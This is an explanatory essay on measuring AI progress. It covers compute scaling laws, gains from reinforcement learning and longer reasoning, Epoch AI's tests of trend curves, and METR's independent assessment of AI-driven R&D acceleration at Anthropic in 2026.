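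The older paper credited the transformer with only about 20% of the gains from methods, but it warned that this might be too low if transformers also let developers make better use of added compute. Gundlach and colleagues put the figure at 72%. Their result depends on extrapolating about five orders of magnitude, from LSTM runs that used less than 10^17 FLOP to the scale of interest. Better settings for the LSTMs might also have narrowed their gap with transformers. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain when the team made the difference between the power laws 25% larger or smaller.

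A method of this kind raises both k and b in the equation for capability, so the gain can no longer be divided cleanly between compute and methods. Suppose that, on an invented scale, an old method adds 6 points for each tenfold increase in compute, a new one adds 8, and both score zero at 10^22 FLOP.

| Method | Score at 10^24 FLOP | Score at 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 12 | 18 |
| New | 16 | 24 |

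A company that moves from the old method at 10^24 FLOP to the new one at 10^25 gains 12 points. If it changes the method first, it gains 4 points from the method and 8 from compute. If it adds compute first, it gains 6 points from each. Methods therefore account for a third of the gain in the first case and half in the second, and the scores provide no basis for choosing between the two splits.

The measured rate of progress can depend on which architecture the models are compared with. Suppose developers discovered nothing new and only trained larger versions of the same modern transformer, with compute growing about fourfold a year, as it has historically. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the models' efficiency would still appear to grow by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but would not grow at all compared with a plainer transformer.

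How much this distorts recent estimates depends on how far apart the compared models are. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, works through the problem in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), using examples in which all the numbers are invented. He asks whether AI could rapidly improve its own algorithms while the supply of computing hardware stayed roughly fixed.

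A hypothetical company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Matching the newer model with the 2025 algorithms would take 10^26 FLOP, so the 2026 algorithms look about 3.3 times as efficient. But some of that apparent gain comes from the larger run. To remove that effect, the company would train a model with the 2026 algorithms using only 10^25 FLOP and estimate how much compute the 2025 algorithms would need to match it. If they would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold, and about a quarter of the apparent gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from the larger run.

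The correction is modest because compute only tripled between the two models. Davidson's other example is mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. He imagines that this design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25. Someone who compares models from before its discovery with models trained years later, with 1,000 times the compute, would credit the design with the full factor of 4. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, which would keep the distortion small, and he asks them to publish the figures that would settle the question. Outside estimates that span a decade are much more prone to this distortion.

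Methods of this kind make future progress depend more on compute than the earlier shares suggest. In the table of invented scores, a company limited to 10^24 FLOP gains 4 points from the new method instead of 6. Gundlach and colleagues say that limits on compute could also delay discoveries, because a method that helps only at large scale may show little benefit in small experiments.

Ho points out in Epoch AI's February 2026 review that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than methods that depend on scale do.

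### GPT-5's higher score from less compute

A comparison of two OpenAI models is the strongest evidence that frontier progress comes from more than added compute. Epoch AI's researchers concluded that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out about five months earlier. But Epoch AI's data from September 2026 give GPT-5 an ECI of 150.0 and GPT-4.5 an ECI of 137.6. With k at 0.168, closing that gap through compute alone would have taken about 28 times the training compute GPT-4.5 used.

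The comparison overstates how far the frontier moved in those five months. GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model, and OpenAI's o1, released ten weeks before it, already scored 142.7. GPT-5 was only 2.5 points ahead of o3-pro, the best model just before it. Most of the 12-point gap is therefore the difference between models trained to reason at length and one that was not. The training figure also leaves out the extra compute that reasoning models use while answering.

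That objection doesn't apply to a second case, because both are reasoning models. GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute, according to Ho and colleagues. The two companies probably differed in how efficiently they trained their models. If the difference came from a month of progress in methods, efficiency would be improving by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, per year.

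Neither case contradicts the logarithmic law, which applies to a fixed recipe. GPT-5's recipe would presumably have produced a better model with a larger run. But the best models kept improving through 2025 even though not every new leader needed more training compute than the last, so steady improvement over time does not by itself show that compute caused it.

### The missing compute figures for 2026

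Outsiders can't repeat the calculation for the current frontier. In Epoch AI's data, four closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic raised the ECI record between January and August 2026: GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5. The data include their release dates, scores and margins of error but not their training compute, and there appear to be no public estimates elsewhere.

Scores alone don't show whether progress came mainly from larger training runs or mainly from better methods. Claude Fable 5 reached an ECI of 162.5 in June 2026, 12.5 points above GPT-5's score ten months earlier. If methods had improved at Ho and colleagues' central rate, they would account for about 6 of those points, and the rest would imply roughly five times GPT-5's training compute. But their range for the gain at fixed compute runs from about 0.1 to 0.5 units a year. At the low end, Claude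 Fable 5 would have needed about 14 times as much compute as GPT-5, and at the high end less than twice as much.

Missing figures also distort estimates of how much less compute later models need to match earlier ones. OpenAI's o1 may have reached Grok 3's level first, and with less compute, but its training compute isn't public. MIRI's analysis therefore starts from Grok 3, which makes the later reductions in compute look larger if o1 took less compute to train. Even for open models, developers rarely publish how much compute they use after pre-training, which has become more important as they train models to reason.

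## Reinforcement learning and longer thinking at run time

Most of the fits described so far relate scores to pre-training compute. Since late 2024, much of the improvement in frontier models has come from using compute for reinforcement learning after pre-training and for longer reasoning when a model answers.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. Writing the attempts may take up most of the hardware. In one typical setup, 64 of 80 chips generated attempts and the other 16 updated the model. The developer pays for reinforcement learning once, while inference compute is an expense every time the model is used.

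### The two o1 charts

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 with two charts of its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. One plots accuracy against the logarithm of the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the logarithm of the compute used for answering. Accuracy rises fairly smoothly in both.

The compute axes have no numbers, so readers can only estimate ratios. By Toby Ord's estimates, reported in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a roughly hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, and a similar increase in thinking compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore added about 17 percentage points for training and 30 for thinking. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*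 points out that plotting costs on a logarithmic axis is unusual.

Both charts also cover the middle of the accuracy range, where an S-curve is nearly straight, so they show little about where the gains would level off.

### A sigmoid for reinforcement learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied the levelling off directly. They fitted this curve to a model's success rate on mathematics problems:

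score = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

This formula is the earlier sigmoid in log compute, written differently. C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, measured in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour). R₀ is the score at the start, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the score has risen halfway from R₀ to A. B is the efficiency parameter, and a higher B means a steeper climb.

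The whole study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, and its largest run used 100,000 on a model with 8 billion parameters. For that run, the fit gave a ceiling of 64.5%, a midpoint of about 10,900 GPU-hours and a B of 1.7. Those values imply the following progress:

| Compute (GPU-hours) | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21% |
| 10,900 | 50% |
| 25,000 | 80% |
| 50,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 98% |
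| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% |

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, excluding the unsettled early stage, and the rest of the run closely followed the forecast. Using the first 16,000 GPU-hours of a larger model's run, they predicted its results up to 45,000 GPU-hours with similar success.

The main forecast was easier than the doubling of compute suggests. According to the fitted sigmoid, the model had already made 93% of its possible gain by 50,000 GPU-hours, and the second half of the run added at most about 3 percentage points, so a forecast of no further improvement would also have come close. The choice of curve still mattered, because a power law fitted to the same data put the ceiling at 100%, while actual scores levelled off near 65%. When the researchers excluded data from before 5,000 GPU-hours, the power law's ceiling fell to 74% and the sigmoid's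 stayed at 64.5%.

The ceiling depends on the training recipe and is not a general limit on reinforcement learning. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised it from 61% to 64.5%, although progress was slower at first. The larger model's ceiling was 71%. Some methods that led at low compute fell behind as compute increased, so a developer who compares recipes only in short runs can pick the wrong one.

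These forecasts also depend on a stable training recipe. A version of the method used for DeepSeek's R1 model became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to results on 1,000 problems held out from the same collection as the training problems. Accuracy on AIME also rose, but they did not set out to predict results on new kinds of task.

### Two laws that fit the same data

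In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley tested the sigmoid against a simpler law, a straight line in log compute, on outside benchmarks. They trained two copies of a 14-billion-parameter model, one on mathematics alone and one on mathematics and code. They fitted both laws to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, by which point the runs had used nearly twice as much compute.

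For the mathematics-only model on AIME 2024, the sigmoid accounted for 98.1% of the variation in the fitted scores and the line for 98.2%. Their published coefficients give these predictions:

| Compute (GPU-hours) | Sigmoid | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26.6% | 26.3% |
| 2,000 | 30.7% | 30.2% |
| 3,500 | 33.0% | 33.4% |
| 7,000 | 34.7% | 37.3% |
| 35,000 | 35.9% | 46.4% |
| 350,000 | 36.1% | 59.5% |

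The model scored 33.1% at step 200, a score both curves reach at around 3,500 GPU-hours. The curves differ by half a point or less up to there, by more than 10 points with ten times as much compute, and by 23 points with a hundred times as much. The choice of law therefore determines whether this recipe is predicted to be nearly exhausted or to have most of its gains ahead.

The extra training did not settle whether the straight line or the sigmoid fits better. The mathematics-only model stayed closer to the straight line, while the model trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the sigmoid predicted. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics benchmarks but less so for coding and planning. Doubling the compute is also a weak test, since the two laws' predictions still differ by less than 3 points in the AIME example.

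The researchers offer a theoretical reason why both laws fit well. In their simplified model, reinforcement learning gradually shifts probability towards strategies that solve the problem. Both laws approximate this process closely over a short range, and the error shrinks with the square of the range's width. A good fit over a short range is therefore no evidence for one law over the other.

A sigmoid's ceiling can be measured only once scores have begun to level off. Khatri and colleagues had data from well past that point. Without such data, the estimate can depend on minor choices, such as the unit of compute. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the estimated ceiling for the model trained on mathematics and code was 48.5% with compute measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% with compute measured in training steps. Frontier models' ceilings can be uncertain for the same reason. Meta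 reported in April 2026 that its Muse Spark model's training scores rose in a straight line with the logarithm of reinforcement learning steps. That trend could continue for a long time, or it could be the middle of a sigmoid.

### Success within k attempts

The simplest way to spend more inference compute is to let a model try again. If a model has a chance p of solving a question in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

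chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The benchmark score is the average of this over all questions. Suppose a benchmark has three questions, which a model solves 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the time.

| Attempts | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 3.7% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 25% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 100% | over 99.9% | 63% | 88% |

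On each question, the chance of failing every time falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The average success rate rises much more gradually, by 22, 32 and 30 points for successive tenfold increases in attempts, because the questions differ so much in difficulty. Earlier studies found that results on whole benchmarks follow a power law in the number of attempts. Truong and colleagues note that this happens only when a benchmark contains many questions that the model almost never solves. The curve therefore depends on the mix of questions as well as on the model.

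The formula counts a question as solved if any attempt is right, but a user still has to identify the right one. On AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt. Taking the most common answer among 64 attempts gave 83%, and using a trained scoring system to choose among 1,000 gave 93%. Right answers are easier to identify when they are programs that can be tested. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, a version of o1 scored 213 points under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem and 362 when OpenAI allowed it 10,000.

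Repeated sampling also helps to show what reinforcement learning adds. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, the original 14-billion-parameter model solved 16% of the AIME 2024 questions in one attempt and 32% within four. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, it solved 33% in one attempt. Part of the improvement came from the model usually solving on its first attempt questions that had previously taken it several. The developer's one-time training compute therefore replaced some of the compute that users would otherwise need for repeated attempts.

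With 1,024 attempts, the original model solved 27 of the 30 questions and the trained model solved 25. That lead is fragile because it comes from two questions, one of which the original model solved only three times and the other only once. Reinforcement learning can do more than reduce the number of attempts a model needs, since on BoxNet, a task the original model rarely solved, it raised the success rate within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

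### Whether the gain was a one-off

Developers could increase the compute used for reinforcement learning very quickly because they started with so little. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of its pre-training compute. They also report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much for o3 as for o1, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

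Growth of that kind can't last. If reinforcement learning costs 3.75% as much as pre-training, a 27-fold increase makes the two equal. A company with a fixed budget can raise reinforcement learning's share 50-fold, from 1% to 50%, while cutting pre-training only by about half. After that, even devoting the whole budget to reinforcement learning would only double it. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* concludes that growth in reinforcement learning must eventually slow to that of total training compute, about fourfold a year, and that progress in reasoning models may slow as well.

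If scores follow the logarithm of reinforcement learning compute, slowing the growth of that compute from tenfold to fourfold a year would cut its contribution to the yearly gain by 40%. The faster trend of reasoning models comes from a period when this compute was catching up, so a forecast that extends the trend could be too high. But better training recipes could make up the difference, since performance ceilings appear to be movable.

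Ord argues that reinforcement learning is also a poor substitute for longer thinking. In the o1 charts, the line for reinforcement learning is about half as steep as the line for thinking, so he estimates that matching the gain from 100 times as much thinking would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. That factor is about 4,300 if the slopes are measured in percentage points and about 11,000 if they are measured in log odds. According to Epoch AI, Ord found the later steps from o1 to o3 and from o3 to GPT-5 broadly consistent with his estimate.

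Epoch AI doubts that so few points on an unlabelled chart can support a firm conclusion, and it expects the returns to have improved since. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, performance rose more than twice as steeply with the best recipe as with an older standard one, though at far lower compute than OpenAI used. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient when it was a small part of the training cost. These objections weaken Ord's exchange rate but don't remove the limit set by the compute budget, because a better recipe gets more from each GPU-hour without letting reinforcement learning outgrow total compute.

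### What longer thinking costs

Ord also worries about the cost of each use. He thinks reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs, so users get the benefit only if they pay for those outputs. A company can spread the cost of a $100 million training run over a billion uses, at 10 cents each. But if a model has to think ten times as long, every use costs ten times as much, however many customers there are.

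Epoch AI agrees that new capabilities can be expensive when they first appear, but argues that they get cheaper as smaller models learn to match larger ones, models reason more concisely, and software and chips improve. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI's rough estimate is that such costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

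Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at a given level of performance also fell, by more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Price per token is weaker evidence here, because a reasoning model may write many more tokens. Epoch AI also warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use, which would exaggerate the fall in cost.

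The two positions mostly concern different models. Ord's costs apply to the best model at release, while Epoch AI's trend tracks the cost of a fixed level of capability over time. If the full fivefold to tenfold saving applied to the strongest models, a user with a constant budget could buy five to ten times as much thinking each year as the year before. But some of the saving comes from distillation, which doesn't help the strongest model, so cheaper inference will make existing abilities widely available faster than it improves the best models.

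*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (Greenblatt, 2026) separates two reasons why the cost of running models may rise. A model may think longer about the same task, or it may take on a larger task that needs more work anyway. A week-long project also costs more than an hour's work when a person does it, so the relevant comparison for larger tasks is with the cost of human labour, which may rise just as fast.

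In July 2026, METR proposed making that comparison with an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the agent achieves the same improvement as people would with the same money. People are a better buy than the agent only when the budget is larger. The measure includes the cost of tokens, labour and experiments, whereas the time horizon does not fully specify how much an agent may spend.

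METR measured AI agents' expenditure horizons on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Answers from two experienced contributors implied that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work, which costs roughly $2,500. METR then ran six AI agents, starting from a record of about 86 seconds set in March 2026. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements, but GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did not. The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000, which buys an improvement of only about 1.2% at the human rate.

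The agents' progress flattened as they spent more, possibly because they can find only certain kinds of improvement and soon run out of them. The formula for repeated attempts has the same limit, since a question with a p of zero stays unsolved at any k. In most runs, about 70 to 90% of the money went on experiments, and METR thinks more efficient software could cut that cost considerably without changing the horizons much. The results cover only agents working alone in one contest, and METR expects that a researcher working with an agent could often do better than either alone.

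## Whether the trend has bent since 2024

Capability scores have risen faster since 2024 than before, at least in mathematics and programming, where most of the evidence is. The best public models improved at an almost constant pace from September 2024 to the summer of 2026. METR's assessment of Anthropic points to another speed-up since October 2025, but the company's public models show only part of it, and outsiders can't check the rest.

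### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested which curves best predicted four measures of capability. Two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. The third was a new index of mathematics benchmarks, including MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and a mock competition. The fourth was the index built from WeirdML alone. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, with t as time and the other letters as constants:

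| Curve | Formula | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | stays constant |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning and other models | changes once, possibly with a jump |
| Piecewise line | one line, or two with a break chosen from the data | changes at most once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | rises, but ever more gently |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | rises by a fixed amount each year |
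| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | keeps rising |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | rises by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at a finite date |

Because the time-horizon scale is already logarithmic, the exponential curve means that each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last.

A curve that can bend usually fits old data better than a straight line, so the researchers judged the curves by their forecasts instead. For the ECI, they fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured its errors on later ones. They then added the next data point, refitted the curves and repeated the process. They had chosen in advance to rank the curves by their errors over the following six months. A longer period would have been a harder test, but they had too little data.

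The reasoning split forecast best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast as other models. But on any one measure, several curves that keep bending upwards also forecast well. The test therefore supports a speed-up but doesn't show whether the pace has settled or is still rising. Those two possibilities lead to very different long-range forecasts.

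Companies now release models more often, which can look like faster progress when every release counts as a data point. The researchers' broad conclusions held when they repeated the analysis with only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and with daily values interpolated between record-setting models. They also checked whether leaving out a single model or a block of days changed which curve ranked first.

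Separating reasoning models from other models still benefits from hindsight. A forecaster in June 2024 could not have drawn a line for reasoning models, because OpenAI had not yet released any. The test shows that the split describes the change well, and that it forecasts well once several reasoning models exist, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the break.

The split also does not identify the cause, because developers made several changes within a few months. They began to train models to write out their reasoning, did more reinforcement learning and used more compute on each answer. Epoch AI treats "reasoning" as a rough label for all of these changes.

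On the WeirdML index, a single straight line gave the best forecasts. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break. But the exception fits Epoch AI's warning about the other three measures, which mostly cover mathematics and programming. AI companies have deliberately worked on these subjects, which suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

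*METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January update, gives a similar figure for the time horizon alone. It estimates that the horizon grew about threefold a year before 2024 and has grown about tenfold a year since, which makes the newer trend 2.1 times as steep on a logarithmic scale. The essay predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning accounts for a sizeable share of compute spending.

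### A constant pace after the break

The ECI showed no such slowdown by the summer of 2026. In September, Epoch AI reported that the frontier had advanced at a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared two years earlier. The best non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year.

This is compatible with the acceleration that Epoch AI found in April. A series that changes slope once has a bend if the data begin before the change, and no bend if they begin after it. Epoch AI's scores show both:

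| Period | Change in the best score | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to September 2024 (GPT-4 to o1-mini) | 126.2 to 136.6 | 7.0 |
| September 2024 to August 2025 (o1-mini to GPT-5) | 136.6 to 150.0 | 14.8 |
| August 2025 to June 2026 (GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5) | 150.0 to 162.5 | 14.9 |

The pace doubled after the first period and then stayed the same. These figures depend on the first and last model in each period, but a line fitted through all 13 record-setting reasoning models also rises by about 14 points a year. None of the 13 is much more than two points from that line. Most of the curved alternatives imply that the pace kept rising, in which case the last period should have been faster than the one before.

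The size of the 2024 break is less certain than the rates of 14 and 6 points a year suggest. The lower rate depends heavily on GPT-4, which scored 126.2 in March 2023. Almost a year later, Claude 3 Opus scored only 126.5, but the best non-reasoning score then rose 11 points in 12 months, to 137.6. If GPT-4 is excluded, reasoning models improved only about 1.3 times as fast as other recent models.

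GPT-4's score has a 90% confidence interval from 120.8 to 130.1, so the flat year may be partly measurement error. If the flat year was real, progress sped up early in 2024, several months before o1, so reasoning can't fully explain the speedup. Reasoning models did bring a jump in scores, with o1 7.5 points ahead of the best non-reasoning model when it came out in December 2024.

The 21 months of steady progress after o1-mini matter more for a forecast from mid-2026 than the uncertainty about 2023. Extending that trend would add about 7 ECI points in six months and 21 in eighteen. The trend is based only on public models, though, and METR has since reported on models that Anthropic had not released.

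### What METR found at Anthropic

METR examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute, the efficiency of training methods and staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key staff. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes at length their account of this access and their main findings. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is AI systems developing better AI systems.) Anthropic kept some particularly sensitive subjects out of the interviews and withheld a small amount of other information.

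The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have grown an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, said Anthropic appears to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

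METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. Most of that comparison period comes after the bend that Epoch AI found, so METR is reporting a further acceleration.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. If that is right, the compute term in the equation for the yearly pace is no larger than before, and the extra progress must come from b, which covers methods and data, or from methods that get more out of each tenfold increase in compute. Other uses of compute could still matter, since models may use more while answering, which would raise their scores, and researchers may have more for experiments, which could speed up the discovery of better methods without any help from AI.

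METR roughly estimates that AI accounts for 80% of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If Anthropic's pace has risen to 1.9 times its old level and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.18 times the old level, so AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. METR calls the 80% figure very uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

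For now, AI mostly assists Anthropic's researchers rather than working independently. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says the 12-fold uplift that staff reported comes from informal Slack polls and is twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because staff gave them little thought and partly because one person's higher output doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor.

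AI can speed up individual engineers much more than it speeds up their company's overall progress. *My picture of the present in AI*, an earlier outside estimate, started from engineers who work 1.6 times as fast with AI and arrived at an overall speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.2. The speed-up shrinks partly because engineering is only part of research labour. It shrinks further at the steps in Cotra's calculation from labour to methods and from methods to overall progress.

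### Evidence that outsiders can't see

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, and METR could disclose the removals. According to METR, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR's researchers had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

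Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and show competitors how to go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, though how much is hard to determine.

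Readers can compare the 1.9 with public scores, but they can't check the 80% that way because, as Cotra points out, Anthropic removed METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. The missing evidence might not settle the matter anyway. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. METR's team also disagreed on some points.

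An independent group with this much access is still a better source than the company alone, especially shortly before Anthropic's planned stock-market listing. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR relies on donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models.

### One jump or a faster pace

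Another possible explanation is that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic developed soon after Claude Opus 4.6, was a single large improvement, and that Anthropic's models otherwise progressed at their old rate. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the size of the improvement in its title. Eight months of progress in two months would put Anthropic six months ahead of its earlier trend.

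Epoch AI's index provides a rough check, although it is not the AECI and its table has no score for Mythos Preview. A line fitted through Anthropic's best public models, from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, rises by about 13 points a year. The next table extends that line and shows how far above it each later model scored. The last column gives the expected distance if Anthropic's pace had doubled at the start of October 2025.

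| Model | Release | ECI | Points above the old line | Expected from a doubled pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 150.0 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 155.9 | 1.4 | 7.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 157.7 | 1.7 | 8.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 6.0 | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 3.5 | 10.7 |

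All six models are above the old line, but none is as far above it as a doubled pace would imply. Opus 4.7 was 1.4 points above, within its margin of error. Fable 5 was six points above, or a little over five months ahead at the old pace. That is close to the six-month lead implied for Mythos Preview, as one would expect if Anthropic had made one jump and then returned to its usual rate. Opus 5 scored slightly below Fable 5. These scores typically have margins of two to three points in either direction, so the small differences between the models mean little.

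Anthropic's explanation of Mythos Preview also fits a jump. The company interviewed the people who made the advances behind the model and concluded that they had done so without significant help from AI. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate publicly, because the details were sensitive. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considers a larger training run another likely factor and cites AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess that Anthropic had scaled up or improved pre-training. A human discovery or an unusually large run could raise capability without speeding up later improvements.

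METR's finding on training compute makes the second of these causes less likely to explain the whole year, although one large training run could still have affected a single model. METR's view that AI was not the only important cause in late 2025 is consistent with Anthropic's account. The case for AI-driven acceleration therefore depends mainly on what happened after Mythos Preview.

Mythos Preview showed hardly any jump on some tests. Microsoft evaluated it on CTI-REALM-50, a cybersecurity benchmark on which models still had room to improve, and its score was almost exactly on the trend line, according to *How good is Mythos?*. A model can also be far ahead of its own company's trend but close to the industry's. The essay considers OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview clearly tied on the cybersecurity evaluations it examined, including broader challenges from the UK's AI Security Institute.

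### What the unreleased models add

METR had data on three models that Anthropic completed after those in the earlier public comparison. The Indian Express reports that these models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. Anthropic's technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR got 1.9 by including newer unreleased models.

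Suppose Anthropic's models improve at the old pace for a year, apart from one jump worth an extra six months of progress. They make 18 months of progress in 12, or 1.5 times the usual amount. If the jump comes in the middle of the year and the models are released at even intervals, a straight line fitted only to that year's models has about 1.75 times the old slope. A single jump could therefore produce a figure close to the 1.7 in the Haiku report.

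The estimate rose when METR added the newest models, which suggests that Anthropic gained further on its old trend after Mythos Preview. If the earlier jump had been the only change, later models should have lowered the estimate, because the same jump spread over two years would add only a quarter to the average pace. Mowshowitz says this rules out a single jump, which is probably too strong a conclusion from a few additional models on an index that outsiders can't reproduce. A second jump would also raise the estimate, but the rise is still the best public evidence that the faster pace continued.

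Comparing released and unreleased models also requires consistent dates. If a chart dated older models by their release and newer ones by the end of training, two months before release, the newer ones would appear two months further ahead of the trend. Over a single year, 12 months of progress would appear to have taken ten, a speed-up of 20%.

### Why 1.9 may be too high or too low

The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers statistical error in one version of the analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4.

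Part of that drop may reflect Anthropic catching up. On Epoch AI's index, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about three points behind GPT-5 in September 2025, and Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the frontier for a while, partly by adopting methods that others already use. Once it leads, any further acceleration also speeds up the frontier.

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Anthropic's models also have an uneven profile, doing better on programming benchmarks and worse on mathematics than their overall scores would suggest. The gap in mathematics had shrunk to within a point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Catching up in a weak subject raises an overall index, but those gains end once the weakness is gone.

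METR gives two reasons why the figure may be too high. The AECI consists of tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the improvement in more open-ended work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the past year look exceptional. If the normal pace was 25% faster than in those years, for instance, an acceleration of 1.9 times would become about 1.5 times.

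The estimate may also prove too low if AI takes over more research tasks and speeds up progress further. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to this in methods, data or compute over the next 12 months. But its view of the possible obstacles changed several times as it received more information, and it isn't confident in its current view. This possibility concerns how much progress might speed up in the future, whereas METR's reasons for thinking the estimate too high concern the past year.

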